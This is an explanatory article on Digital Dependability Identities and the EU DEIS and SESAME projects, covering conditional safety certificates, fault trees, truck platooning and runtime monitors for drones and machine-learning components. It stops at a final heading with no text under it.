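# Digital Dependability Identities and the EU DEIS project

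## What problem were Digital Dependability Identities meant to solve?

Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs) were meant to show that machines from different makers are safe together even when nobody has examined that combination beforehand. A DDI is a machine-readable file that accompanies a system or one of its components. It contains the maker's claims about safety and security, the evidence for those claims, and the conditions that other equipment must meet for the claims to be true. Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, proposed the idea in 2015 with the University of Hull, Siemens and the Austrian engineering company AVL List. The European research project DEIS developed it between 2017 and 2019, and a later project, SESAME, adapted it for teams of robots.

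### A tractor and a baler

*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term, takes its example from farming. A round baler picks up cut hay or straw from a long row, called a swath, and rolls it into bales. A function called Tractor Implement Management lets the baler control the tractor that pulls it. Over a standardised data link, the baler sets the tractor's speed and steering angle, and it can also operate the power take-off, the shaft through which the engine drives attached equipment. Once the driver starts the process from a screen in the cab, the baler steers the tractor along the swath, stops it when the bale reaches its set size, and ejects the bale. The driver can then start the next one.

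The tractor and baler may come from different companies, and the screen, satellite positioning unit or optional scanner may come from a third. The scanner sits on the front of the tractor and measures the position and volume of the swath. A hypothetical market with ten tractor models, ten balers, five screens and five scanners would already have 2,500 combinations, and every new model would add more. Manufacturers cannot analyse them all in advance, so the products then on sale worked only in fixed pairs of tractor and baler that their makers had studied thoroughly during development. A farmer with any other pair could not use the function, even if both machines used the same data protocol.

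The tractor might accelerate or steer by itself during baling, or start moving while someone is standing next to it. For their example, Schneider and colleagues assumed that manufacturers had agreed to hold the baler company, as maker of the baling application, responsible for the whole automated combination, including a tractor it did not build. The company's engineers can look up which commands the tractor accepts in the interface standard, but not how likely the tractor is to carry out a command wrongly.

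### Why certification assumes a closed system

A tractor and baler working this way form a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and controls physical equipment, often in connection with other such systems. Dependability is a system's ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. SESAME's *D4.1 Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021), by Hull and Fraunhofer IESE, uses the word to cover safety, reliability, availability, maintainability and security. A system can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a tractor that often refuses to start is unreliable but can still be safe.

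Safety work starts from hazards, conditions or events that could lead to harm, such as the tractor moving off from a standstill. Engineers judge the risk of each hazard by how severe and how likely the harm is, and in some standards also by whether a person could still prevent it. From this they derive an integrity level, a grade for how rigorously the design must control the risk. In the baler example, this hazard receives level d on the agricultural scale if bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10% of operating time, as might happen close to housing. If exposure is only 0.1 to 1%, the less demanding level c is enough. Other industries have their own scales, and A is the least strict grade for cars but the strictest in aviation.

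Engineers then have to show that the design meets the grade, and one of their main tools is the fault tree. It starts from the hazard and works backwards through its causes, joined by logical ANDs and ORs, to individual faults such as a broken sensor. Suppose the tractor moves off only if the baler sends a false command AND the tractor's own check fails to stop it. If the first failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 100, and the two are independent, the hazard has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The baler company can estimate the first probability, but the second depends on the tractor's internal design, and without it the company cannot finish the calculation. The company also cannot be sure that the failures are independent, since a fault in a shared power supply might cause both. This is one reason why, as Schneider and colleagues point out, combining safe components does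 not automatically produce a safe system.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence such as fault trees and test results, that a system meets its dependability requirements. If it covers only safety, it is called a safety case. Engineers normally complete this argument before release, so they need to know what the finished system will consist of. According to the DEIS white paper *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities*, established standards had "closed standalone systems in mind" and relied on a complete understanding of the system and its surroundings. By contrast, Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, describe connected systems that join in temporary configurations, dissolve and regroup, so the configurations one system may enter over its lifetime are unknown and potentially infinite. The connected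 whole may also behave in ways that are hard to predict from its parts.

Assuming the worst about every tractor would keep the baler safe but remove most of the benefit. In the 2015 example, the only level of service that the baler can always offer, whatever it is connected to, excludes automated steering and acceleration from a standstill. The practical problem is therefore how to make useful functions available where they are safe, without a separate engineering study for every pair of machines.

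### What the 2015 paper proposed

Schneider and colleagues based the DDI on the digital identity, the data that uniquely describe a person or thing and its relationships. A DDI contains the dependability requirements on a component or system, the arguments that it meets them, and safety analyses as evidence. It also describes how faults pass through the component and what the component needs from others. The researchers call the DDI "a living dependability assurance case" because engineers create it during design, issue it with the product and keep it up to date for as long as the product is in use. A tractor's DDI would give the baler company the information missing from its fault tree, or at least a claim it could rely on.

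For this to work, companies along a supply chain must be able to read each other's DDIs. Schneider and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect them all to adopt the same engineering method, so they called for an open, common format that did not depend on any particular tool. (DEIS later built this format, the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel, around an existing standard for assurance cases.) A company assembling a system should be able to compile the system's DDI from those of its components, and suppliers should be able to leave out details that would reveal their intellectual property.

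The second requirement concerned the cost of assurance before release. Suppliers should be able to generate DDIs from information already in their tools, and software should help trace how a design change affects the safety of the whole system. The paper gives the example of the car industry, where it is not unusual to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year. Much of this work is repetitive, and a DDI that could predict whether a component fits several variants would save some of it. Meeting this requirement would be worthwhile even if no DDI ever ran on board a vehicle.

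Some combinations of systems come about only after the products are sold, so DDIs "must become executable specifications" that computers can evaluate during operation. The proposal included a central registry where a manufacturer could look up the DDIs of systems already in use and check whether a new product would fit. For combinations that change quickly, each system would carry its DDI on board and evaluate it automatically together with those of its partners, without a human decision if necessary. Besides a yes or no, the evaluation should determine how far the systems must restrict their functions to remain safe.

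These requirements conflict somewhat, because a supplier wants to hide the inner workings of its product, while a stranger who connects to it needs reasons to trust the supplier's claims. The paper addresses this partly through the format, which can record how far to trust the issuer of an argument. For certificates that systems evaluate in operation, it also calls for safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to check the full argument by hand before issuing them, so that the systems compare conclusions people have already examined.

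The safety properties that one product claims and another requires can be compared only if both are expressed in the same terms. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that each industry would have to formalise and standardise the properties that its products may claim or require. For example, tractor and baler companies would need to agree on what protection against self-acceleration at standstill means and how to express its integrity level. DDIs therefore still require manufacturers to agree, but they replace many agreements about particular pairs of products with one for the whole industry. That agreement should take far less work to use once it exists, but competing companies have to negotiate it first.

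### From ConSerts to the DEIS project

Part of the idea already existed in Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, whose guarantees hold only while stated conditions are true during operation. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE had published an article on them in 2013. The 2015 paper applies them to the baler example, using a certificate with three levels. The highest permits full automation, the middle permits it only in certain areas, and the lowest permits the restricted service described above. The system could use a satellite position and an annotated map to determine whether it is working near houses, though the paper simply assumes that this mechanism would itself be safe.

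They present ConSerts as an "embryonic" form of DDI, limited to safety and not yet mature. Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity*, a short web page written after DEIS had developed the concept, lists ConSerts alongside fault trees as one of several techniques and says their integration is still incomplete.

DEIS, short for Dependability Engineering Innovation for Cyber-Physical Systems, was the attempt to turn the proposal into working technology. It ran from January 2017 to December 2019 with a budget of about €4.9 million, under grant 732242 of the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. AVL List in Graz coordinated its ten partners. Fraunhofer IESE contributed ConSerts and its safety modelling tool safeTbox. Hull contributed HiP-HOPS, a method that builds fault trees automatically from a system model. Hull's Yiannis Papadopoulos had first published it with John McDermid in 1999.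 York's Tim Kelly was known for his work on dividing safety arguments into modules, which a DDI has to do to fit into a larger assurance case.

The industrial partners supplied problems to try the technology on, and some also supplied methods. Siemens had worked on component fault trees, which give each component its own small fault tree, and it brought a problem from railway signalling. AVL brought its vehicle simulation software. General Motors took part through its propulsion engineering centre in Turin, with a project on monitoring drivers' health. Politecnico di Milano's *DEIS* (2017) describes the university's task in that project as supplying the cameras. Portable Medical Technology, a small software company, brought an app for cancer specialists. The remaining partners were the engineering firm Ideas & Motion and a research centre for regulated software at Dundalk Institute of Technology.

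CORDIS's *Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS*, the project's entry in the European Commission's research database, lists four use cases, which Armengaud and colleagues had set out in detail at the start:

- A car measures the physiological state of its driver, sends the data to a cloud service for analysis, and can activate automated driving functions if the driver falls ill.
- A driving simulator evaluates automated functions, building on earlier work on an assistant that controls a car's speed as it approaches a series of traffic lights.
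- Suppliers of the European Train Control System, whose trackside and on-board parts often come from different companies, exchange safety requirements, models and assessments as DDIs.
- ONCOassist, a decision support app for oncologists, connects to hospital record systems and checks through DDIs that the two can exchange patient data dependably.

The railway case most resembles the tractor and baler, because it has two suppliers, a shared interface and a hazard that either side could cause. But the DDIs were to be exchanged while engineers were still developing and certifying the equipment, not evaluated on a moving train. The case addressed the cost of assurance more than the problem of unforeseen combinations. The cancer app involved systems that first connect in operation, but the main concern there was the integrity and security of data rather than the risk of a machine injuring someone.

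### DDI, runtime DDI and EDDI

The term Executable Digital Dependability Identity, or EDDI, seems to have come later than the 2015 paper, although that paper already called for executable specifications. The DEIS white paper uses the term "runtime DDIs", and none of the titles in CORDIS's list of DEIS deliverables and publications contains "EDDI".

The name Executable Digital Dependability Identity (EDDI) belongs to the SESAME project. SESAME ran from January 2021 to December 2023 with just under €7 million of public funding, according to EFFRA's *SESAME*, an entry in a European manufacturing research portal. When the University of York (2021) announced the project that April, its technical co-director Nicholas Matragkas counted EDDIs among its "novel concepts". Hull, York, AVL and Fraunhofer IESE took part in both DEIS and SESAME. The SESAME methodology report describes the EDDI as "the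 evolution of the DDI concept". An EDDI can contain everything that a DDI does, and adds functions that monitor a robot, diagnose faults and recommend a response. The same report suggests reading the abbreviation as "Extended DDI" for the version that engineers use before release.

The report also contrasts EDDIs with DDIs, which it describes as static artefacts of the design phase. That is a little unfair to the original proposal, which included evaluation in the field as one of its three requirements. It is a more accurate description of DEIS at the time of the white paper, which says that working out the concrete form of runtime DDIs had "not been a principal objective" up to that point. In DEIS usage, a runtime DDI is the part of the assurance case that a system carries on board to judge safety during operation. An EDDI is SESAME's later extension of it, with monitoring and diagnosis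 built in.

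## What does a DDI contain, and how do engineers use it before release?

Before a company releases a product, its engineers build the full version of the DDI, called the design-time DDI. It contains an assurance case and the engineering models that serve as evidence for it. Most companies keep these apart. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (Zeller, 2021) describes projects in which experts write the safety argument by hand, list hazards in spreadsheets and spread the remaining work across various tools. If someone then changes a fault tree, an expert has to remember which sentences in the safety case depended on it. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider et al., 2020) treats this missing connection between argument and evidence as a fundamental problem, and the design-time DDI is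 mainly meant to provide that connection.

### The argument and the models behind it

The argument follows the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard of the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. A metamodel defines which elements a model may contain and how they may connect. SACM grew out of older methods such as the Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. DEIS chose SACM partly because it was already a standard, which might help other companies accept DDIs, and partly because it lets engineers divide an argument into modules.

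A SACM file keeps the claims in one package and the evidence in another, where engineers can also record who carried out an analysis, when, and by what technique. Another package defines the terms used in the claims. The DEIS white paper gives the example "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated". An ordinary safety document would contain this claim only as text, but in SACM "H1" can link to an entry in the project's hazard log, with its causes and consequences, and "sufficiently mitigated" can link to a reusable phrase that engineers have explained. Software can then find the right hazard, but engineers still have to decide how much mitigation is sufficient.

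The evidence comes from several linked models. A design model describes the system's functions and components and how they connect. A hazard and risk model records the hazards, the risk of each and the safety requirements that follow. Failure models trace how faults lead to the hazards. They can be failure mode tables, which list the effects of each possible fault, or fault trees. They can also be Markov chains, which treat the system as a set of states, such as working, degraded and failed, with a rate for each move between them. A security model covers possible attackers, their goals, the weaknesses they might exploit and the countermeasures.

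Siemens favoured component fault trees for the failure models. Each component's tree has inputs for failures arriving from other components and outputs for failures the component passes on. When engineers connect two components in the design, software can connect their trees in the same way and assemble a fault tree for the whole system.

In the DEIS-funded paper *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018) compared this method with ordinary fault trees on two real systems, which they disguised. One system combined satellite positions, received over two redundant channels, with readings from a sensor. The ordinary analysis needed a separate tree for each way the system could fail, and the trees for total and partial loss of position data differed by a single logic gate. An engineer who changed one component therefore had to find and revise every tree it affected,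 whereas with component fault trees the engineer could go straight to that component's tree.

The researchers also found drawbacks. Modelling one channel and copying it saved work, but the copy is misleading if a single fault can disable both channels, so engineers still have to look for common causes. The researchers considered it very risky to reuse a component's tree in a new system without rethinking the component's surroundings. In the second case, software generated an ordinary fault tree from the components. This tree was logically identical to the hand-drawn one but hard to follow, which is a problem because authorities still expect ordinary trees. These observations come from engineers at Siemens and Bosch, who did not measure time saved or errors avoided.

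### What the common format adds

The Open Dependability Exchange metamodel (ODE) combines SACM with all these models in one format. According to Fraunhofer IESE, its developers specified it in Ecore, a modelling language for software tools, and can export it to common formats such as XML. SACM alone can attach a hazard list and a fault tree to a claim, but it does not define how the two relate. The ODE does define such relations. For example, a hazard belongs to a function, and certain failures can cause it. Software can therefore start from a claim about a hazard and follow links to the functions involved, then to their fault trees.

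A link can be weak (text that names a document or model) or strong (a query that fetches the current value from the model). If an engineer types a failure rate into the argument and later revises the fault tree, the argument still shows the old number. With a query, software can fetch the new one.

Companies also use different names for the same thing: one tool may have "connectors" where another has "links". The ODE includes a mapping between such names and the general concepts they stand for, so that engineers can write a check once and apply it to models from several tools. The translation did not work equally well in every direction. At the time of the white paper, models could pass both ways between the ODE and HiP-HOPS, Hull's fault tree tool. Models in SysML and AADL, two widely used design languages, could pass through HiP-HOPS into a DDI but not back again. (The white paper also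 compares the ODE with SafeML, a language for adding safety information to SysML diagrams. It is unrelated to the later machine-learning monitor of the same name.)

DEIS's researchers acknowledged that the ODE was still "a quite complex metamodel" after they simplified it, so it was worth trying on a safety case they had not designed around it. *Argument-Driven Safety Engineering of a Generic Infusion Pump with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Frey and colleagues, 2020) used the public safety documentation of an infusion pump, a device that delivers fluids or drugs to a patient, and concluded that a DDI could capture the relevant safety aspects. This is evidence that the format is broad enough for an existing safety case from another industry, but not that using it would have made the pump safer or cheaper to assess.

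### From supplier to integrator

The integrator, the company that assembles the whole system, first sends the supplier a DDI containing the functions it needs, the interface, and the dependability requirements on that interface. The supplier's tool can turn this DDI into a design outline with placeholders for the evidence the supplier must provide. After developing the component, the supplier delivers it with its own DDI.

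Creating that DDI was only partly automatic at first. In Fraunhofer IESE's safeTbox, an engineer had to manually select the design models, failure models and arguments to export. DEIS wanted software to collect these after the engineer chose a component and the kinds of information required. Work on the tools continued after the project. The programme of the SAFECOMP 2020 safety conference lists a demonstration by Jan Reich, Ioannis Sorokos and Marc Zeller of software for creating, integrating and validating DDIs.

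Suppliers can withhold confidential detail in two ways. They can publish an interface that cites selected claims without revealing the argument behind them. They can also replace a fault tree with its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the failure. In the tractor example, the baler's false command and the failure of the tractor's own check form one such set. An integrator can use the cut sets in its calculations without seeing the full tree and the design it reflects, but it has less to examine. For example, if two suppliers list a power failure under different names, the integrator may not notice that both depend on the same power supply.

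The integrator then joins the suppliers' arguments, adding reasons why the claims of one component meet the needs of another. It can prepare a template in advance, which might require every critical hazard to have a claim for each component that might contribute to it. Software then fills in the names and evidence. Because the integrator joins the DDIs through their arguments, one supplier can use HiP-HOPS and another component fault trees. But a design change inside a component does not automatically update the failure models of the whole system. DEIS hoped to connect the suppliers' failure models more closely where suppliers were willing to share them.

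When a supplier sends a new version, software can follow the links from the changed model up to the claims that rely on it and show engineers which ones to review. Before DDIs, *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposed adding notes to a safety argument so that software could flag suspect evidence, much as programmers' tools detect out-of-date files, but the checks were not yet implemented. With a DDI, software can also read the values inside the models, so it can check a file's contents as well as its age.

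### A train control requirement, step by step

In the European Train Control System, the integrator must prove that the trackside and on-board equipment is safe in combination. The Subset-091 specification defines the hazards and sets a tolerable failure rate for each part. For the safety-related trackside functions, the limit is 0.67 failures per billion hours. One installation running continuously at that rate would fail about once in 170,000 years, so engineers cannot demonstrate it by testing alone and must rely largely on analysis.

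Engineers first enter the requirement in the DDI as a claim and link its terms to the trackside functions, the hazard and the target. The supplier then builds component fault trees for its equipment. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that any one of three components can cause the failure and that each fails 0.2 times per billion hours. The rates add up in an OR connection, so the total is 0.6 failures per billion hours.

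Next, a script does the check that a safety expert would otherwise do by hand. It finds the hazard and the functions linked to it, reads the failure rate from the model and compares it with the target. Here 0.6 is below 0.67, so the result is "true". If the supplier later replaces one component with a cheaper part that fails 0.3 times per billion hours, the total rises to 0.7 and the evidence no longer supports the claim. An engineer looking only at the new part's data sheet could easily miss this, because 0.3 is well below the limit for the whole trackside system.

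DEIS had not yet settled on a language for such scripts when it wrote the white paper. Reich, Zeller and Schneider (2019) later presented scripted checks in *Automated Evidence Analysis of Safety Arguments Using Digital Dependability Identities* and illustrated them on the train control system. Reich and colleagues say the method uses both component fault trees and records of how engineers produced and maintained the evidence. The records matter because a fault tree can give an acceptable number but describe an earlier version of the design.

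The integrator can also use DDIs as machine-readable data sheets to choose between suppliers. For a sensor that detects balises, the transponders fixed to the track, it could compare cost, service life and failure rate with its own targets. In the white paper's example, the target is 2 failures per billion hours at 40 °C, and a supplier offers 3 at 30 °C. The integrator can reject that part because it performs worse even in easier conditions. A supplier offering 1.5 at 30 °C, a case added here for illustration, would be harder to judge because the part's failure rate at 40 °C is unknown. The DEIS researchers warn that comparing parts without considering such conditions could lead to an entirely wrong choice. They also recommend comparing assumptions about vibration, radio signals and how the driver reacts to certain events.

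### When an attack causes the hazard

General Motors' driver health monitor shows why a fault tree needs to cover attacks as well as broken parts. The system estimates heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen from a camera image. If the driver seems seriously ill, it can alert emergency services and have the car move to a safe place. The car might take control from a healthy driver if a sensor were faulty or someone falsified the health data.

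In the ODE, a security violation is a type of failure, so engineers can place both causes under the same hazard. They can combine the two analyses because attack trees, which security specialists use to break an attacker's goal into the steps to reach it, have the same structure as fault trees. The combined tree shows which security weaknesses could lead to physical harm. It does not necessarily give a probability, and the DEIS researchers describe this link as qualitative. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a sensor breaks, but attacks are harder to estimate this way because an attacker may choose the moment and try again.

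The researchers also advised against merging the safety and security risk assessments. Stealing a driver's health data causes no physical injury, so a team concerned only with safety might ignore that risk. The researchers therefore kept the security assessment separate and passed only the attacks that could injure someone to the hazard analysis. A threat may require action under only one assessment, but engineers have to make its risk acceptable under both.

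At General Motors, separate boards reviewed safety and security, and the project team had to reconcile their instructions. DEIS expected DDIs to help the team find conflicts before the first formal review and avoid some intermediate rounds of approval, though the boards would still have to approve the design.

### What an automatic check cannot establish

A DDI can pass every check and still describe an unsafe system. The white paper envisages software that merges the suppliers' DDIs and fills in the combined claim. If no errors or missing references remain, the paper counts the system as "successfully argued to be adequately dependable", which goes too far. If nobody had thought of the tractor moving off from a standstill, the template would still create a claim for every hazard on the list, each claim could have evidence, and no reference would be missing. Similarly, a fault tree that omits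 a shared power supply gives a misleadingly low failure rate, which then passes the comparison with the target. Software can find missing or outdated evidence and numbers that contradict a requirement, but it can't check whether the models describe the machine correctly, because it only compares them with one another.

Scripts can prevent slips in repetitive work, such as forgetting to recheck a requirement after a change. Reich, Zeller and Schneider list the elimination of human error among the benefits of scripts, but people still write them, and one mistake could affect every safety case that uses them. As a precaution, DEIS described each check in both ordinary language and code, so that safety engineers who are not programmers could judge whether the code did what they intended.

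People make the most difficult judgements before the automation starts. Zeller assumes that they have already identified the hazards, assessed the risks and derived the safety requirements by hand, and that they also define the basic structure of the argument. In the train control example, Subset-091 supplies the hazards and a numerical limit, but a company building a new kind of machine would have no such list. Zeller suggests that simulation could eventually help to find hazards, but it would have to represent the machine's surroundings and the people in them as well as the machine.

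Engineers can at least show why they trust a hazard list. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes confidence arguments, which a DDI can include to explain why its assumptions are likely to be complete. An independent assessor can then challenge those reasons, and Zeller's process keeps such assessors for both the product and the tools used to develop it. DEIS also designed its automation to rely on an engineer for questions too difficult for software, so the models in a design-time DDI do not all have to be fully formal.

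## How can connected systems check their safety during operation?

Two machines that connect in the field need only part of each other's safety case. A baler, for example, needs the tractor maker's guarantees and the conditions under which they hold, but not the fault trees that support them. Engineers therefore reduce the design-time DDI to a runtime DDI, which the machine carries on board.

### From design-time DDI to runtime DDI

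Reich and colleagues demonstrate the reduction on a platoon, in which one truck automatically follows another at a short distance. The engineers start with a safety argument for the pair, because the distance between the trucks depends on both. They then assign each safety measure to the leader or the follower. Where a measure in one truck relies on information from the other, they record a requirement for the truck that needs the information and a matching promise for the truck that supplies it. The researchers recommend dividing the measures to keep these dependencies few, since each one takes effort to define.

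Each manufacturer can then certify its truck separately, including every variant its engineers have prepared. The runtime DDI keeps the promises and requirements, the logic that connects them, and a list of conditions to monitor. It leaves out the hazard analysis, the fault trees and the detailed argument.

### How a ConSert works

DEIS wrote this logic as a ConSert, the conditional certificate used in the baler example. A guarantee is what a system will provide, such as a speed reading with a limited error. A demand is what it needs from another system. Runtime evidence is a yes-or-no condition that the system checks during operation, such as whether a sensor is working or the outside temperature is below a limit.

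Schneider and colleagues defined a ConSert in 2015 as a set of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. Each service has one function for each level of guarantee. The inputs are demands and runtime evidence, combined with ANDs and ORs, and the output shows whether the guarantee holds. Engineers rank the levels from best to worst, and the system offers the best one that holds. Engineers can also add a default level with no conditions, which may be that the machines do not cooperate.

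A demand specifies a property, a bound on it, and the integrity level with which the other system must assure that bound. For example, a speed reading accurate to 2 km/h at ASIL B would not meet a demand for the same accuracy at ASIL D, the strictest level for road vehicles.

Evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no others. They check their runtime evidence, determine their guarantees and pass these to the systems that use their services. Those systems compare the guarantees with their own demands, add their own runtime evidence and pass the result further up. The system at the top runs the joint application and is responsible for the safety of the whole combination, as the baling application was in the farming example. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) explains that one system has to take charge for as long as the cooperation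 lasts, because a participating system can be responsible for its own function but does not have a view of the whole.

### Two trucks in a platoon

Trucks in a platoon save fuel because the follower drives in the leader's slipstream. The gap has to be shorter than a human driver could safely keep, so software controls the follower's speed while a person drives the leader. Reich and colleagues rate the hazard of the gap becoming smaller than the safe distance as ASIL D.

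They take the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The model is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, since no car can avoid being hit by others. For one vehicle behind another, the safe distance is:

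$$d_{\text{safe}} = \left[ v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_F\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + \rho\,a_F)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L} \right]_+$$

- $v_F\,\rho$ is the distance the follower covers at its current speed $v_F$ during its reaction time $\rho$.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a_F\,\rho^2$ is the extra distance if the follower happens to be accelerating as hard as it can, at $a_F$, during that time.
- The first fraction is the follower's braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. $b_F$ is the weakest braking that engineers assume for the follower.
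- The second fraction is the leader's braking distance from its speed $v_L$. $b_L$ is the strongest braking they assume for the leader.

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula gives the difference between the two stopping distances in an unfavourable case, where the leader brakes hard and the follower reacts late and brakes weakly. It omits the reaction time of the leader's driver because the gap does not change during that time.

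This example uses illustrative values, not the researchers' own. Suppose both trucks travel at 80 km/h. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at 1 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s². The leader brakes at 6 m/s². The follower needs about 62.9 m to stop and the leader 41.2 m, so the safe gap is about 21.7 m.

For each quantity in the formula, engineers can either assume the worst case and justify it or measure the quantity during operation. For example, Reich and colleagues suggest assuming that no leader brakes harder than 9.81 m/s², a limit that engineers could justify with physics. In the illustration, that assumption would increase the gap from 21.7 m to about 37.7 m, and the follower would lose much of the slipstream.

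The researchers keep worst-case assumptions for acceleration and braking, and monitor the speeds and the communication delay. The delay matters because the follower's reaction time includes it. At 80 km/h, a truck covers 6.7 m in 300 milliseconds. Their two ConSerts contain these levels:

| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed measurement and engine-based speed calculation both healthy |
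| Leader | Reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based speed calculation healthy |
| Follower | High quality: safe distance with a short gap | Communication delay under 300 ms, own speed reading healthy, leader's error at most 2 km/h |
| Follower | Medium quality: safe distance with a longer gap | Communication delay under 300 ms, own speed reading healthy, leader's error at most 4 km/h |

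If no level holds for the leader, it offers no safe speed reading, and if none holds for the follower, there is no platoon. The leader evaluates its ConSert first because it doesn't depend on any other system. The follower is at the top because only it can bring the platoon into a safe state if the radio link fails.

If the leader's electronic stability system fails, the leader loses its wheel-speed measurement. It can then no longer guarantee the 2 km/h bound, but it can still guarantee 4 km/h from its engine-based calculation. The follower's best guarantee no longer holds but its second still does, so the platoon continues with a larger gap. A design with only one acceptable level would have to end the platoon. "Medium quality" refers to performance, and the follower must keep a safe distance at both levels.

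The error matters only if the leader is slower than it reports, because it will then stop sooner than the follower expects. In the illustration, the required gap is 21.7 m with exact data, 23.7 m if the leader may be 2 km/h slower than reported, and 25.7 m if it may be 4 km/h slower. After the sensor failure, the follower therefore has to drop back by 2 m. Until it does, the gap is shorter than the new calculation requires, so a working design would need a margin for the transition.

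### What EDDIs add

Checking whether a message arrived within 300 milliseconds is fairly simple, but it is harder to determine whether a drone's battery will last or whether its camera software still recognises people in poor light. The monitors in SESAME's EDDIs calculate answers to such questions and pass them to the ConSerts.

*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered arrangement of ConSerts for a group of drones. At the lowest level, each method of finding a drone's position has its own ConSert. The satellite-based one uses signal quality and the results of attack detection, while the camera-based one uses the health of the camera and the reliability of the image recognition. Above them, a navigation ConSert determines the accuracy available, and the best level is an error below 0.5 m. Each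 drone's own ConSert combines this with the reliability of its propulsion, communication and power. Depending on the result, the drone may continue and take on extra work, continue with its own task only, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. Software at the top level compares the results from all drones and determines whether they can complete the mission as planned, need to redistribute tasks or cannot finish.

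*SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) estimates how likely a drone is to fail. It starts from a fault tree and replaces some of its fixed failure probabilities with models that respond to live readings. A simplified version uses the battery level, the processor temperature and the state of the motors. The battery has a Markov model with four charge levels, and the calculation starts from the state that matches the current reading. A similar model for the motors accounts for their arrangement, because some six-rotor drones can keep flying after losing a rotor. If a motor fails, the software moves to the matching state and recalculates the chance of losing the aircraft.

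For the processor, the researchers use the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to ageing:

$$\text{MTTF} = \text{MTTF}_{\text{ref}} \Big/ \exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_r}-\frac{1}{T_a}\right)\right]$$

MTTF is the mean time to failure, $T_a$ the actual temperature and $T_r$ the reference temperature, both in kelvin. $E_a$ is the activation energy, which sets how strongly heat speeds up failure, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The researchers use a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours at 29 °C and an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts. At 60 °C, chosen here as an example, the mean time to failure would fall to about 340 hours. SafeDrones combines the three parts into a failure probability and a mean time to failure for the whole drone. If the probability exceeds a threshold (0.9 in the researchers' demonstration), the drone can abort its mission or land. A ConSert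 can also use the result, expressed as high, medium or low reliability.

**SafeML** checks whether a machine-learning component is receiving data similar to the data it was trained on. It cannot measure accuracy directly during operation because the correct answer for each new image is unknown. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) explains that SafeML instead stores the distribution of each feature in the training data and later compares it with a batch of live data. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 30% of the training images but 70% of the live images are darker than a certain level, the gap at that level is 0.4. If the distance is below a threshold, the system relies on the component. If it is slightly above, the system can collect more data, and if it is far above, the system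 can call an operator.

The method depends on the batch size and distance threshold that engineers choose before release. The comparison is unreliable if the batch is too small, but larger batches take longer to collect. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one misses dangerous changes. Farhad and colleagues calculate the batch size statistically and take the first threshold from test images that the component classified wrongly. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it assumes that errors in use will resemble those in testing. Three years later, *Q-SafeML* (2025) still listed threshold tuning as a challenge. Distance is also only an indirect sign of error, because a component can classify an unusual image correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

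**SINADRA** estimates the risk of the current situation, so that a vehicle doesn't always have to assume the worst. Reich and Trapp (2020) designed it to imitate how people judge risk under uncertainty. It can take in the road layout, weather, traffic rules and the behaviour of others, and it processes them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose a truck ahead has a 10% chance of braking sharply if it is approaching a queue and a 1% chance otherwise. If the camera software is 80% sure that there is a queue, the chance of sharp braking is 8.2%. SINADRA uses such estimates to classify the risk of a planned action. In the drone system, Nikolaou and colleagues use it when image recognition is uncertain. The drones scan the area again immediately if the risk of having missed a person is high, and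 otherwise move on.

**The security EDDI** looks for attacks in progress. In *SESAME: Automated Security Assessment of Robots and Modern Multi-Robot Systems*, Papoutsakis, Hatzivasilis and colleagues (2025) describe how engineers prepare it. Engineers describe the system, then use public databases and scanning tools to find known weaknesses in its parts. They match these weaknesses to known types of attack and build attack trees from the matches. During operation, intrusion detection software inspects the network traffic and publishes alerts about anything suspicious. A separate program for each tree receives the alerts and traces the attack from the individual steps at the leaves towards the goal at the root. An alert about false position messages, for example, could lead a ConSert to stop relying on satellite navigation. An attacker who reaches the root has achieved the goal, so the most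 useful warnings come earlier. An attack that matches no tree may still cause an alert, but the programs cannot trace where it leads.

### Limits of checking safety in operation

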